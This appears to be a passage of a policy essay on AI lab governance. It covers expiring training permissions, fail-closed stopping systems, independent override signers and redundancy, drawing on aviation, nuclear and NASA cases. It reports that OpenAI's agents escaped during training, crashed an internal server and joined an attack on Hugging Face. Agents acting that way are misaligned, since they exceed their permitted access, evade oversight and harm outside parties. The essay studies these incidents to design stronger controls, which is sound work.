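### What research on defaults can tell a lab

There is good evidence that defaults affect what individuals choose. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online whether they would donate their organs. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% who remained donors when they had to opt out. With no default, 79% agreed, so the opt-in default seems to have put off many people who were willing to donate.

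Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In most of those with an opt-out system, the law counted nearly everyone as a willing donor, compared with less than 30% of people in the countries with an opt-in system. The number of actual donations differed much less. After allowing for other differences between the countries, they estimated that an opt-out system increased donations by about 16%. Hospitals still have to identify possible donors and carry out the transplants, and families can often refuse, so the number of donations doesn't depend only on the default.

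*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. The average effect of defaults was 0.68 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% when they had to opt in to roughly 75% when they had to opt out. The effect varied a lot between studies and tended to be larger for consumer choices than for environmental ones.

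A default pause is unlikely to have an effect this large on a lab's executives. People often keep a default because changing it takes effort, because they take it as advice, or because it already feels like theirs. An executive facing a pause that costs $10 million a day will spend an afternoon on paperwork to end it. The executive also knows who wrote the rule and why, so won't mistake it for neutral advice. The launch date, rather than the pause, probably already feels like the company's own.

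A firm with a strong motive can undermine a default, as American banks did with overdraft fees. From 2010, the Federal Reserve barred them from charging these fees on cash withdrawals and one-off card payments unless the customer had opted in. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) describes how banks that earned a lot from the fees marketed overdraft coverage heavily and made it very easy to opt in. Many of the customers who overdrew most often opted in, although the rule was mainly meant to protect them.

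A lab's lawyers can also look for ways around the rule's wording. If the rule requires permission for a new training run, they can argue that the lab is continuing an old one. The studies of individuals involve little of this, because people filling in donor forms don't have lawyers to interpret the wording for them.

There are still good reasons to make a pause the default, but they have less to do with inertia. Under that default, the launch team has to chase any missing result, and someone has to sign the decision to continue, so investigators will have a document to read if the model later causes harm. These benefits don't require executives to be lazy or easily nudged, but work must actually stop when permission runs out.

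### OpenAI's thirty-minute clock

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts puts the burden of proof in the right place, because a team that is still unsure when the time runs out is supposed to stop. The time limit is also far shorter than any in the nuclear rules for a single broken pump. But the rule only "expects" a pause, so it relies on people to carry it out. If they are still arguing after 30 minutes, the work continues unless something else stops it.

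TechSpot reported that the automatic stop failed in September and somebody had to end the run by hand. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November, describes a fail-closed stopping system, meaning one that defaults to stopping the work if the system itself fails.

The November system should help a great deal when machinery fails, but less when people hesitate to intervene. OpenAI measures its speed from the moment of "a decision to intervene", so someone still has to make that decision, or the company has to write a rule that triggers the intervention automatically. The 30-minute clock also starts only after an alert, so a run that never sets one off could continue indefinitely without anyone renewing its permission, even if the monitoring was missing something.

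Once the September pause had begun, it followed a default-off rule. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, quoted OpenAI's promise to keep training paused until it had confirmed its fix and tested the system further. According to TechSpot, OpenAI also decided not to resume the run that had escaped and planned to start a new one with more alignment work. The company had not yet applied this rule to work that seemed to be going well.

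### A clause under which permission runs out

A lab could turn OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation for frontier training into a default-off schedule, by adding an expiry date and applying it to internal use and release as well. The clause might read as follows, with numbers that each lab would have to set and defend for itself:

1. Permission to train, use or release a model covers only the training run, model version, tools and users that it names.
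2. Permission lapses after 30 days. It lapses earlier if the model moves to a new stage, if a required test is overdue, or if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.
3. When permission lapses, the stopping system halts the work without waiting for anyone to decide. A model already on sale closes to new customers at once and to existing customers after 14 days, or immediately if the lapse followed a serious alert.
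4. A fault in the testing, monitoring or security systems also halts the work, unless the lab has listed that fault in advance. Each listed fault has a repair deadline of one, three or ten days, which the lab may extend once.
5. Renewal requires test results obtained since the last permission, a list of all overdue safety work, and the signature of a person with authority to renew.
6. Staff test the stopping system every week on work that is actually running.

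A well-run project would rarely stop under this clause, because its team could start preparing the renewal on day 20 and have the signature before day 30. The 14-day wind-down comes from the nuclear rules, which give operators time to cool a reactor in stages. A training run doesn't need that time, since stopping it mostly costs money.

The fourth item works like the minimum equipment list. A lab might give itself three days to repair one of two independent monitors, provided the other still works, and one day to restore missing security logs. If both monitors fail, or something not on the list breaks, the work stops. To avoid repeating the Spanair mistake, the engineer who uses the list should also record what caused the fault, and a fault with an unknown cause shouldn't count as listed.

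The most likely way for this clause to fail is that someone renews the permission every month without much thought. After two years, that person would have signed 24 times, and if nothing had gone wrong, they would probably give the 25th renewal even less thought.

Requiring new test results makes it harder to renew a permission on old evidence, but a team can repeat an easy test and call the results new. The lab could require at least some tests to change between renewals. It could also publish how many permissions it had renewed, refused and allowed to lapse, along with every extended repair. A record of 24 renewals and no refusals would give outsiders a reason to ask what would have led the lab to refuse, though it wouldn't prove that the reviews were careless, since the work might have been safe each time.

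A lab can also keep every deadline but narrow what the clause covers. It could split one big training run into several small ones, describe a much more capable model as a minor update, or call widespread use by staff "research". Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, shortly before it had to comply.

The first item in the clause gives some protection, because anything the permission doesn't name needs a new permission. The lab could also total the computing used by all runs that start from the same saved copy of a model, so that splitting a run gains nothing. Lawyers may still find a gap in the definitions. If they do, a narrower definition should at least not take effect until the next renewal, so that nobody can change the rule to save a launch already under way.

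A weekly test would have had a decent chance of finding the fault in OpenAI's automatic stop before September. If stopping a big run costs $10 million a day, a one-hour test costs about $420,000 and a year of weekly tests about $22 million, roughly the same as a two-day pause.

Even 52 successful tests in a row would rule out only a failure rate above about 5.6%, by the same arithmetic as for the 300 escape attempts. The lab could run many more tests on small, cheap jobs, but those results would apply to a big run only if it used the same stopping system and the system worked the same way at that size. The lab would therefore need to test some big runs too.

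Most of these tests would begin with somebody pressing a button, so they wouldn't check the most important part of the clause, which is that work stops when its permission runs out. The lab should occasionally let a permission expire without telling the team using it, and see whether the work stops.

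## Choosing who may sign an override and what the signature must contain

The value of a 30-day permission depends on who renews it. Whoever signs an override accepts a risk on behalf of people who will never see the paperwork. The obvious signer at a lab is the chief executive, who also answers to investors for the launch date.

Older industries have given this kind of decision to several sorts of people. They differ mainly in who employs them, who can overrule them, and what they stand to lose.

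| Signatory | Employer | Who can overrule a refusal | What the signer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector of an airline's most safety-critical repairs | The airline | The head of inspection, or an executive over both inspection and maintenance | A licence, for signing falsely; perhaps promotion, for refusing often |
| Official who lets an American reactor run past a repair deadline | The federal regulator | More senior officials at the regulator | Criticism for being lenient, but no money if the plant shuts |
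| Verifier of safety-critical equipment on a British oil platform | Usually an outside firm that the operator chooses and pays | The operator can carry on, unless the regulator steps in | The client |
| Engineer with sole power to waive space shuttle requirements, as investigators proposed in 2003 | NASA, with money from headquarters instead of the shuttle programme | In practice, the head of NASA | Blame for an accident, but not for a delay |

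### Airline inspectors and production managers

Federal rules require American airlines to list the repairs that could endanger an aircraft if done badly or with the wrong part. Someone other than the person who did the repair must inspect it before the aircraft flies, and that inspector works under a separate inspection unit during the inspection.

A maintenance manager who needs the aircraft at the gate by six can't overrule the inspector. Only the inspector's supervisors can, or an executive in charge of both inspection and maintenance. That executive also wants the aircraft at the gate, so the separation isn't complete. But the rule forces the disagreement up to more senior people, and an executive who has to overrule an inspector by name will probably think harder than a shift manager who can ask somebody else to look.

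When a mechanic at Alaska Airlines wanted to replace a worn nut, nobody formally overruled the mechanic, but the airline more or less asked somebody else to look. A lab could guard against this by treating a failed check as failed until the checker's own superior reverses it in writing, however many later tests the model passes.

### When the regulator signs

A nuclear plant that can't finish a repair before its deadline can ask the NRC for a notice of enforcement discretion, a decision not to enforce the rule for a set period. Under its enforcement policy, the NRC reserves these notices mainly for cases where obeying the rule would force an unnecessary shutdown without making anyone safer. The plant's own safety reviewers must first approve the request, which has to explain why waiting is safe, what extra precautions the plant will take, and how long it needs. Managers can ask by telephone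 and put the request in writing afterwards, so the procedure can work at short notice.

A plant with a notice is still breaking the rule, and the NRC can penalise it for whatever poor maintenance led to the problem. That seems a good principle for a lab too. If an override also excuses the missed deadline, teams will learn that being late has no consequences.

Nuclear companies pay most of the NRC's costs through fees, but they can't switch to another regulator or stop paying an official who refuses them. Even so, NRC officials with no stake in FirstEnergy's profits may have let the company's costs sway their decision about its Davis-Besse plant, as the Inspector General concluded.

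### Verifiers who can object but not stop the work

Britain rewrote its offshore safety law after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. An operator now has to list its safety-critical equipment and have an "independent and competent person" check that the equipment is suitable and stays in good condition. To count as independent, that person must not have been responsible for the equipment, and must be far enough removed from the managers who were to remain objective. The person can work for the operator, but operators usually hire a specialist firm.

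The operator has to invite the verifier's comments on its list and keep a note of any reservations, which an inspector can read later. But the verifier can't shut anything down, and a verifier that objects too often may worry about losing its contract. The installations that the HSE inspected between 2004 and 2007 were already subject to this system. Verification may have prevented something worse, but the HSE still found that many managers did not understand the state of their own plant.

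### The authority that investigators wanted after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, killing all seven crew. A piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, and managers turned them down. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA should have required proof that it was safe.

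The shuttle programme controlled its schedule and also granted waivers to its own technical requirements. The Board counted 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than 36% of those waivers had gone ten years without a review. Some may have been sensible, but people come to treat a waiver without an expiry date as part of the design, and after ten years few remember that it was supposed to be an exception.

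The Board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the requirements, have sole power to waive them, and decide which events counted as anomalies. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

NASA adopted a version of this, which faced a hard test in June 2006. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" for the next shuttle flight because foam might still come loose. The head of NASA, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and decided to launch. Scolese and O'Connor accepted the decision because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle launched on July 4 and returned safely.

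One safe flight can't show that Griffin was right about the odds, but the procedure was much better than the one in 2003. The objections reached the person who decided, everyone knew who that person was, and the objectors could point to a fallback that made the risk to the crew tolerable.

### Boeing's inspectors and the pressure to sign

The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every detail of every new aircraft, so it lets Boeing employees do some of the checking on its behalf. They act for the FAA when they approve a design or an aircraft, but Boeing pays their salaries.

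In 2016, while seeking certification for the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed these employees. Of those who answered, 39% said they had felt undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. A US House committee published the figures in 2020, after two MAX crashes had killed 346 people. The survey can't show how many people gave in to the pressure, or that any particular approval was wrong. But a signature is worth much less if more than a quarter of the signers are worried about reporting pressure.

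Boeing reorganised the system after the crashes, and the problem became smaller but did not end. In 2021 the FAA interviewed a small sample of 32 of these employees, and about a third described pressure or obstacles to speaking openly with the agency. In February 2024 an expert panel requested by Congress reported that the new structure was better but still made retaliation possible, particularly through pay and the rankings Boeing uses to decide whom to lay off first.

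In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed an inspector to sign off a 737 MAX that the inspector had decided did not comply, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The proposed fine was a small fraction of the price of one 737 MAX. Later that month the FAA gave Boeing back some of its power to issue airworthiness certificates, with the company and the agency issuing them in alternate weeks.

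Many of Boeing's inspectors felt pressured even though they had a legal mandate, formal training and a regulator behind them. A lab's safety staff normally have none of these, so a lab that relies on them to refuse should look closely at who sets their pay and who decides on layoffs.

### What made auditors in Gujarat tell the truth

It is hard to tell from Boeing's experience how much would change if someone else paid the inspectors, but a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives a better idea. Factories there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

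Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. For two years, these 233 factories had different rules:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- auditors got a flat fee from a central fund, so the factory could not reward or punish them;
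- a separate team went back to a random 20% of the sites and repeated some of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a chimney. The repeat measurements found that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

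Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly under the new rules, so the selection of more honest auditors doesn't fully explain the difference. The factories also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, probably because they expected the regulator to see their true readings.

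The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from central payment and how much from the repeat measurements. Checking was also easier than it would be for a lab, because a second team can put a probe in the same chimney and find out whether the first reading was wrong. Nobody can compare a judgement that a model is "safe enough" with a known answer, but a lab can recheck the evidence behind it by having an outsider rerun a random fifth of the tests with their own tools and prompts.

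### How much a second signature adds

Two signatures look safer than one, and they can be, but most of the benefit depends on how independent the signers are.

Suppose each signer would mistakenly approve 10% of the overrides that ought to be refused. If two signers judge separately, both approve a bad override only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But if the second signer copies the first signer's decision 80% of the time, out of trust or because they have too much else to read, and judges separately the other 20%, a bad override gets through 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 8.2% of the time. That is hardly better than the 10% rate with one signer.

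Extra signatures also block some overrides that ought to go ahead. If each signer wrongly refuses 10% of good requests, the trade-off looks like this:

| How often the second signer copies the first | Bad overrides that pass | Good overrides refused |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| 20% of the time | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 50% of the time | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 80% of the time | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| Always | 10.0% | 10.0% |

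Refusing 19% of good requests is probably acceptable for a rule meant to stop disasters, since the team can gather more evidence and ask again.

A second signature can let more bad overrides through, because a first signer who knows that somebody else will check may read less carefully. Suppose the first signer approves 20% of bad overrides instead of 10%, and the second signer copies the first 80% of the time and otherwise approves 10% of bad overrides. Then 16.4% of bad overrides get through, compared with 10% for one careful signer.

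People can also make the same mistake without copying each other. If half of each signer's errors come from a flawed test result that would mislead anyone who read it, two signers who never confer will still both approve about 5.3% of bad overrides. Adding more signers could never bring that below 5%. Giving the second signer different evidence, such as an outside test or an interview with the staff who ran the first one, would help more. Each signer should also write down a decision before seeing the other's, which takes little effort and removes the easiest way to copy.

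### Who decides at Anthropic

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve each risk report. If marginal risk played a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also had to approve the report.

Anthropic's version 3.4 keeps the same rule. Version 3.0 promised comments from "separate internal reviewers", while the current text promises only to seek comprehensive internal feedback and no longer requires the people commenting to be separate from those who wrote the report. But Anthropic strengthened the trust in April 2026, so it can now ask for an outside review of a risk report and approve or reject the company's choice of reviewer.

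The Responsible Scaling Officer would not pass the test for an airline inspector, because the officer would be inspecting much of their own work. The officer oversees the policy, proposes changes to it, interprets it in doubtful cases, and approves decisions under it. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who knows the technology about as well as anyone but has an obvious interest in the company's success. Employees can report breaches of the policy to someone who doesn't answer to the officer, and complaints about the officer go to at least one board member. These are decent protections after a bad decision, but they don't require anyone independent to sign off beforehand.

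The trust comes closer to the authority that Columbia's investigators wanted. But its approval is required only when marginal risk plays a major role, and the policy doesn't specify who decides whether it does. If the chief executive and the officer decide, they control whether they need the second signature. They could base the case on the model's own safeguards instead, and the board and trust would hear about the decision afterwards.

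Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers are stricter than those for British offshore verifiers. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also says it should avoid teams that depend entirely on work from labs like itself. But it has to commission a full review only when the public version of a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, and Anthropic doesn't yet require them to finish before the board and trust decide, so a review may arrive after the launch, when it can embarrass the company but can't serve as a signature.

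Anthropic also pays for a roughly annual check on whether it followed its own procedures. The check doesn't assess whether the decisions were right, so a bad override with complete paperwork would pass. As GovAI observed about version 3.0, the risk reports still depend largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, or anyone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Leadership appoints the group's members and its chair for one-year terms and chooses whether to reappoint them. Leadership can also decide without the group, because the framework specifies that the group has no power to "filibuster".

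The advisory group is in a weaker position than Boeing's inspectors, who could at least withhold a signature that the company needed. A member who recommends too many delays may lose their place in the group the next year. Nothing in the framework prevents the chief executive from designating the person who runs the product.

Under OpenAI's newer stage reviews, the advisory group "may" examine the decision at each stage, according to 日本時事新聞. Its involvement therefore still isn't automatic.

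The real check is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a commitment that the committee could require changes or stop a release. Directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they make safety decisions. On paper, this makes the sign-off more independent than in any of the industrial examples, except perhaps NASA's.

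The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested delays to models twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, quotes this testimony. It doesn't identify the models or give the length of the delays, so they are hard to compare with the pauses that OpenAI announced itself.

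The same critics doubt that the committee can do this job properly. They found no evidence that it had its own staff, and its members are part-time directors. When they wrote in September, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI had promised to appoint a second nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring. Two directors who had recently joined both boards ran companies that were prominent OpenAI customers. A director can be conscientious in both roles, but it must be awkward to refuse a launch and also review the company's quarterly revenue.

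That month the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, was joining its board. His technical knowledge should help the safety committee question what it reads, but it can't replace staff who could run a test or visit the team that ran it.

Outside researchers may eventually supply some of that. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The rules cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Altman had promised access like an employee's but that the pilot looked much more restrictive. The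 pilot also has assessors evaluate models without requiring their approval, so, like offshore verifiers, they would have a right to object but no power to stop the work.

### A better pair of signatures

Neither company requires ordinary overrides to have the consent of someone who has nothing to gain from them. A lab could fix this with three people and one route of appeal, without waiting for a law.

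The executive who wants to go on makes and signs the request. This signature records who gave the reason for going on, but doesn't count as approval. The first approval comes from a safety officer whom a board committee appoints for a fixed term of, say, three years. Only the committee can dismiss the officer. It also sets the officer's pay, which should not include shares in the lab, because an officer with $20 million in shares would lose $200,000 if a refusal lowered the share price by 1%.

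The second approval comes from an outside reviewer. Several labs could pay into a common fund, which would keep a list of qualified reviewers and assign one at random to each request, much as in Gujarat. The fund would pay the same fee whether or not the reviewer approved. Only a few organisations can do this work at present, so the same reviewers would be assigned often, and some of them already work with the labs in other ways. Random assignment would still prevent a lab from picking the reviewer most likely to agree.

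If either approver refuses, the chief executive can appeal to the board committee, which must give its reasons in writing. Someone has to be able to overrule a mistaken refusal, as Griffin did, but the airline rule at least keeps that power from the production manager.

A lab may object that outside reviewers are slow and might leak its secrets. Secrecy is a real problem, though labs already let outside testers in under confidentiality agreements. Slow review is less of a problem than it seems, because the work is safe while it is stopped. If a pause costs $10 million a day, a two-day review would cost a substantial $20 million, but the lab can avoid most of that by requesting the review before the old permission runs out.

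### What the override record should contain

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff made a decision that would have been worth recording. Not For Private Gain recounts that on June 27 the company's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a hacking evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7. About 700 agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

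No rule required a stop on June 27, so this wasn't strictly an override, and the advice may have looked reasonable that day. But if someone had been required to write down why it was safe to go on and what would change that view, the crash on July 4 might have ended the permission automatically.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, already does part of this. In it, OpenAI promises to document why a model's risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. But the framework applies mainly to models the company has released, and a documented condition doesn't stop anything unless someone connects it to the stopping system.

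A usable record can fit on one page. The example below returns to the invented lab that wants to launch on Tuesday, while two long hacking tests are still running and its filter is only partly tested.

| Entry | What the lab writes |
|---|---|
| Rule and reason | The rule requires ten days of attacks on the filter, and the team has done three. Two hacking tests are unfinished. We want to launch now because large customers expect the model on Tuesday. |
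| Evidence | The model solved most of the hacking tasks that mark the threshold but failed a few. The filter blocked 1,940 of 2,000 harmful requests. We have not tested requests spread over several conversations. |
| Compensating measures | Only 200 customers with verified identities get access. The model can't run code or browse the internet. A person reviews every flagged request within an hour. |
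| Expiry | Seven days after launch. Earlier if either test reaches the threshold or anyone finds a reliable way round the filter. The stopping system then closes access. |
| Dissent | The head of testing would wait, because the two unfinished tests are the most realistic ones. |
| Signatures | The launch executive requests. The safety officer and the outside reviewer each approve or refuse, with the time and a list of what they read. |
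| Publication | The board committee gets the full record today. The public gets a summary within 30 days, with a reason for anything left out. |

The first entry on the form should honestly state the commercial reason for the override. If the form has no place for "we promised it to customers by Tuesday", people will invent a technical reason, and nobody will be able to judge later whether the commercial reason justified the override.

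The compensating measures have to reduce the particular risk that the missing work would have checked. Here the lab doesn't know how well the filter stands up to patient attackers, so it gives fewer people access and removes the tools that would let the model do the most damage. Extra security for the model's weights might be a good idea, but it wouldn't reduce this risk.

Dissenters should write their own entry. An executive who wants to launch is likely to soften the objection when summarizing it, and dissenters will usually be more precise if they have to sign what they write. They also need protection. Anthropic promises not to retaliate against staff who report breaches of its policy, and it could extend that promise to anyone who records a dissent.

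A lab will find publication the hardest entry to accept, since a detailed record could help attackers. The NRC publishes its enforcement discretion letters, but details of a broken pump are less sensitive than a working method for bypassing a filter. A summary could leave out the method and still give the rule, the length of the override, the number of dissents and the result. One precedent is OpenAI's process, in which, according to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose an incident for publication and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. An outside reviewer with the full record would better judge what the company needs to keep secret.

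### Figures that reveal erosion

Each override may look reasonable on its own, as each longer greasing interval did at Alaska Airlines. Erosion is easier to see in the totals. Here are four quarters at an invented lab:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for an override | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Share refused | 50% | 33% | 11% | 0% |
| Overrides granted | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Of these, extensions of an earlier override | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
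| Median days overdue, all safety work | 3 | 5 | 12 | 31 |

The extensions are the most worrying line. In the fourth quarter, more than half of the overrides extended an existing exception, so the lab was getting used to working without safeguards it had promised to finish. The rising median suggests that one slow supplier isn't the only cause of the delay.

A drop in refusals is harder to interpret, because teams may have learned to make better requests. A short run of approvals may also be due to chance. If the signers still refused a third of requests, as in the second quarter, they would approve four in a row about 20% of the time. They would approve 14 in a row only about 0.3% of the time, so by the end of the year the lab should suspect that its standards have slipped.

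All of these figures can be gamed or misread. A team can withdraw a request if it expects a refusal, so the lab should count withdrawals. Staff can lower the median by leaving one dangerous job undone for a year while they clear many small ones, so the lab should also publish the age of its oldest overdue item. Overrides may fall suddenly only because someone loosened the rule, so the lab should print any changes to the rule beside the figures. A lab that doubles its training runs will need more overrides even if it is just as careful, so it should also publish the number of permissions.

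The lab should decide in advance how it will respond to the figures. For example, a second extension of the same override could go straight to the board committee, and after ten approvals in a row, an outsider could re-examine three of them, chosen at random. If the median rises for two quarters in a row, the lab could stop granting overrides for new launches until it has cleared the backlog.

None of this measures how often the signers approve something they shouldn't, and the 10% in the arithmetic above was a guess. A lab could estimate the rate by planting requests that each contain a serious flaw a careful reader ought to find. In a similar test of airport security, ABC News reported in 2015, undercover testers got banned items past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, failures that the screeners' ordinary records would never have shown. If a lab's signers approved 2 of 20 planted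 requests, their true error rate could still be as high as 28%, at the 95% confidence level. But if they approved 15, the lab would know that its signatures were a poor check.

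## Making a pause affordable with redundancy and reserves

Executives will have less reason to ask for an override if a pause costs less. In the earlier arithmetic, a $200 million pause was justified if the chance of a $50 billion disaster was above 0.4%. If the lab could cut the cost to $50 million, the pause would be justified above 0.1%. Some evidence from other industries suggests that money has this effect. Cohn and Wardlaw found fewer injuries at firms whose cash flow had risen for reasons unrelated to safety.

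Plants and airlines make stops cheaper partly by keeping spare equipment. A lab can keep a spare model and prepare its contracts, computers, finances and staff for a stop.

### Servicing one pump while the other runs

The reactor with two containment spray trains could keep running for 72 hours while staff repaired one of them. Plants can also use that time for planned maintenance. Suppose each train needs two days of servicing a year. A plant with only one train would have to shut down the reactor for those two days or fit the work into a refuelling outage. With two trains, the crew can service one at a time while the reactor runs. At $1 million a day, that saves up to $2 million a year, minus the cost of buying and servicing the second train.

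The effect on the manager may matter more than the $2 million, because a manager who can service a pump without stopping production has little to gain from putting it off until next year.

For four days a year, however, the plant has no spare. If a train fails 1% of the time when needed, the plant would have a 1% chance of having no spray in an accident on one of those days. When both trains are available, the chance is much lower, but probably higher than the 0.01% obtained by multiplying the two failure rates.

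### Failures that disable both units

If two units each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, they fail together 0.01% of the time. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes how engineers use this multiplication to demonstrate levels of reliability they could never show in a laboratory. But according to *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* (Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema, 2004), failures of redundant parts are rarely independent, because the same outside forces may act on all of them.

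Suppose two units each fail 1% of the time, and a tenth of those failures come from a cause that disables both at once, such as a flood or a bad batch of oil. These shared failures happen 0.1% of the time. Two separate failures coincide another 0.9% × 0.9% ≈ 0.008% of the time. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% for independent units.

| Number of units | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
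|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

The second unit is still well worth having, but the third adds almost nothing. An owner with two units would do better to look for the shared cause of failure than to buy another.

Shared causes of failure are easy to miss. In 1982 a British Airways 747, which could fly fairly safely on one engine, lost all four when it flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean. The crew restarted them after the aircraft had glided out of the cloud. The industry had thought losing all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer on Europe's Ariane 5 rocket shut down because it received a number too big for it to handle. Its identical backup had already shut down for the same reason, and the rocket broke up.

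### Sagan's case against adding spares

Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that spares can make a system less safe. The article warned against simply adding guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but the argument applies more widely. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints long extracts from it.

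Part of the argument is that each extra component adds ways for the whole system to fail. Sagan assumed that 40% of aircraft engine failures would also destroy the other engines, as a fire might. If each engine failed on 1% of flights (far more often than real ones do) and an aircraft could fly on any one engine, it would crash on 1% of flights with one engine, 0.8% with two, and 1.2% with three. Spares also need a mechanism to detect a fault and switch over, and Downer points out that engineers can't keep adding backups for that mechanism too.

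People, unlike engines, also know when they have a backup. They may put in less effort because they expect a colleague to catch the problem, as when the first person to sign an override reads it less carefully than a sole signer would. Or they may take more risks. Sagan's main example of this is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather stopped O-rings from sealing a joint in one of its boosters. The night before, four senior managers at Thiokol, which made the booster, had supported a postponement. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that the joint had a second O-ring, but the cold affected both.

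Others have blamed pressure to launch, or rules that had gradually led people to treat a known danger as normal. These explanations are hard to separate, because a backup also gives people who already want to launch a convenient justification.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's results depended heavily on numbers nobody had measured. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn changed one assumption and had each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. The force then became much more effective than it ever was in Sagan's version, and it never collapsed. Extra guards can also make each one more effective, because people who expect to lose a fight may run away. Bunn wanted data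 from mock attacks to settle the matter.

Apostolakis (2004) was more dismissive. According to a library summary, his response, *Redundancy and nuclear security*, said that redundancy as Sagan had discussed it had little relevance to nuclear security. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later tested Sagan's three claims in a computer simulation, which supported two of them. Shared failures made security worse, and shirking wasted effort and aggravated those failures. Bolder behaviour did not itself cause a backfire, but it left the system more exposed to a shared failure. The simulation contains no data on real guards, so it can't show how large these effects are.

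A spare usually seems to help, though by less than multiplying the failure probabilities would imply, and people will probably be tempted to use up some of the benefit, for example by deferring maintenance. A manager with two working pumps can put off servicing one because the other is fine, then put off servicing the second for the same reason next month.

An idle spare can also break without anyone noticing. In 1995 the FAA criticised the rudder control on the Boeing 737 because its backup part did so little work that it could fail unnoticed. Downer quotes the concern that this could leave an aircraft "a single failure away from disaster" for long periods.

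### An older model as the spare

A lab's most useful spare is probably an older model that has already passed its safety tests. If the lab has to withdraw its newest model, customers can use the older one until the pause ends. Anthropic already does something similar for individual requests. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay about the company's plans to go public, describes how requests that trip the biology and cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, go to an older, weaker model, with a notice to the user each time.

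The two models may share a fault, as Ariane's computers did. They may use the same misuse filter, run on the same servers and have been trained on much of the same data. If a lab pauses because attackers have found a way round the filter, switching to an older model behind the same filter won't fix the problem, although a weaker model can probably do less damage. The lab should therefore list what the two models share and separate what it can. It should also retest the older model against new attacks, because a pass from a year ago is little evidence that the model can withstand methods invented since.

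The lab could avoid the silent failure that worried the FAA by sending 5% of ordinary traffic to the older model all year. Engineers would then find out within hours if the older model stopped working. Tests of the fallback belong in the same backlog as other safety work, because otherwise they will be easy to forget.

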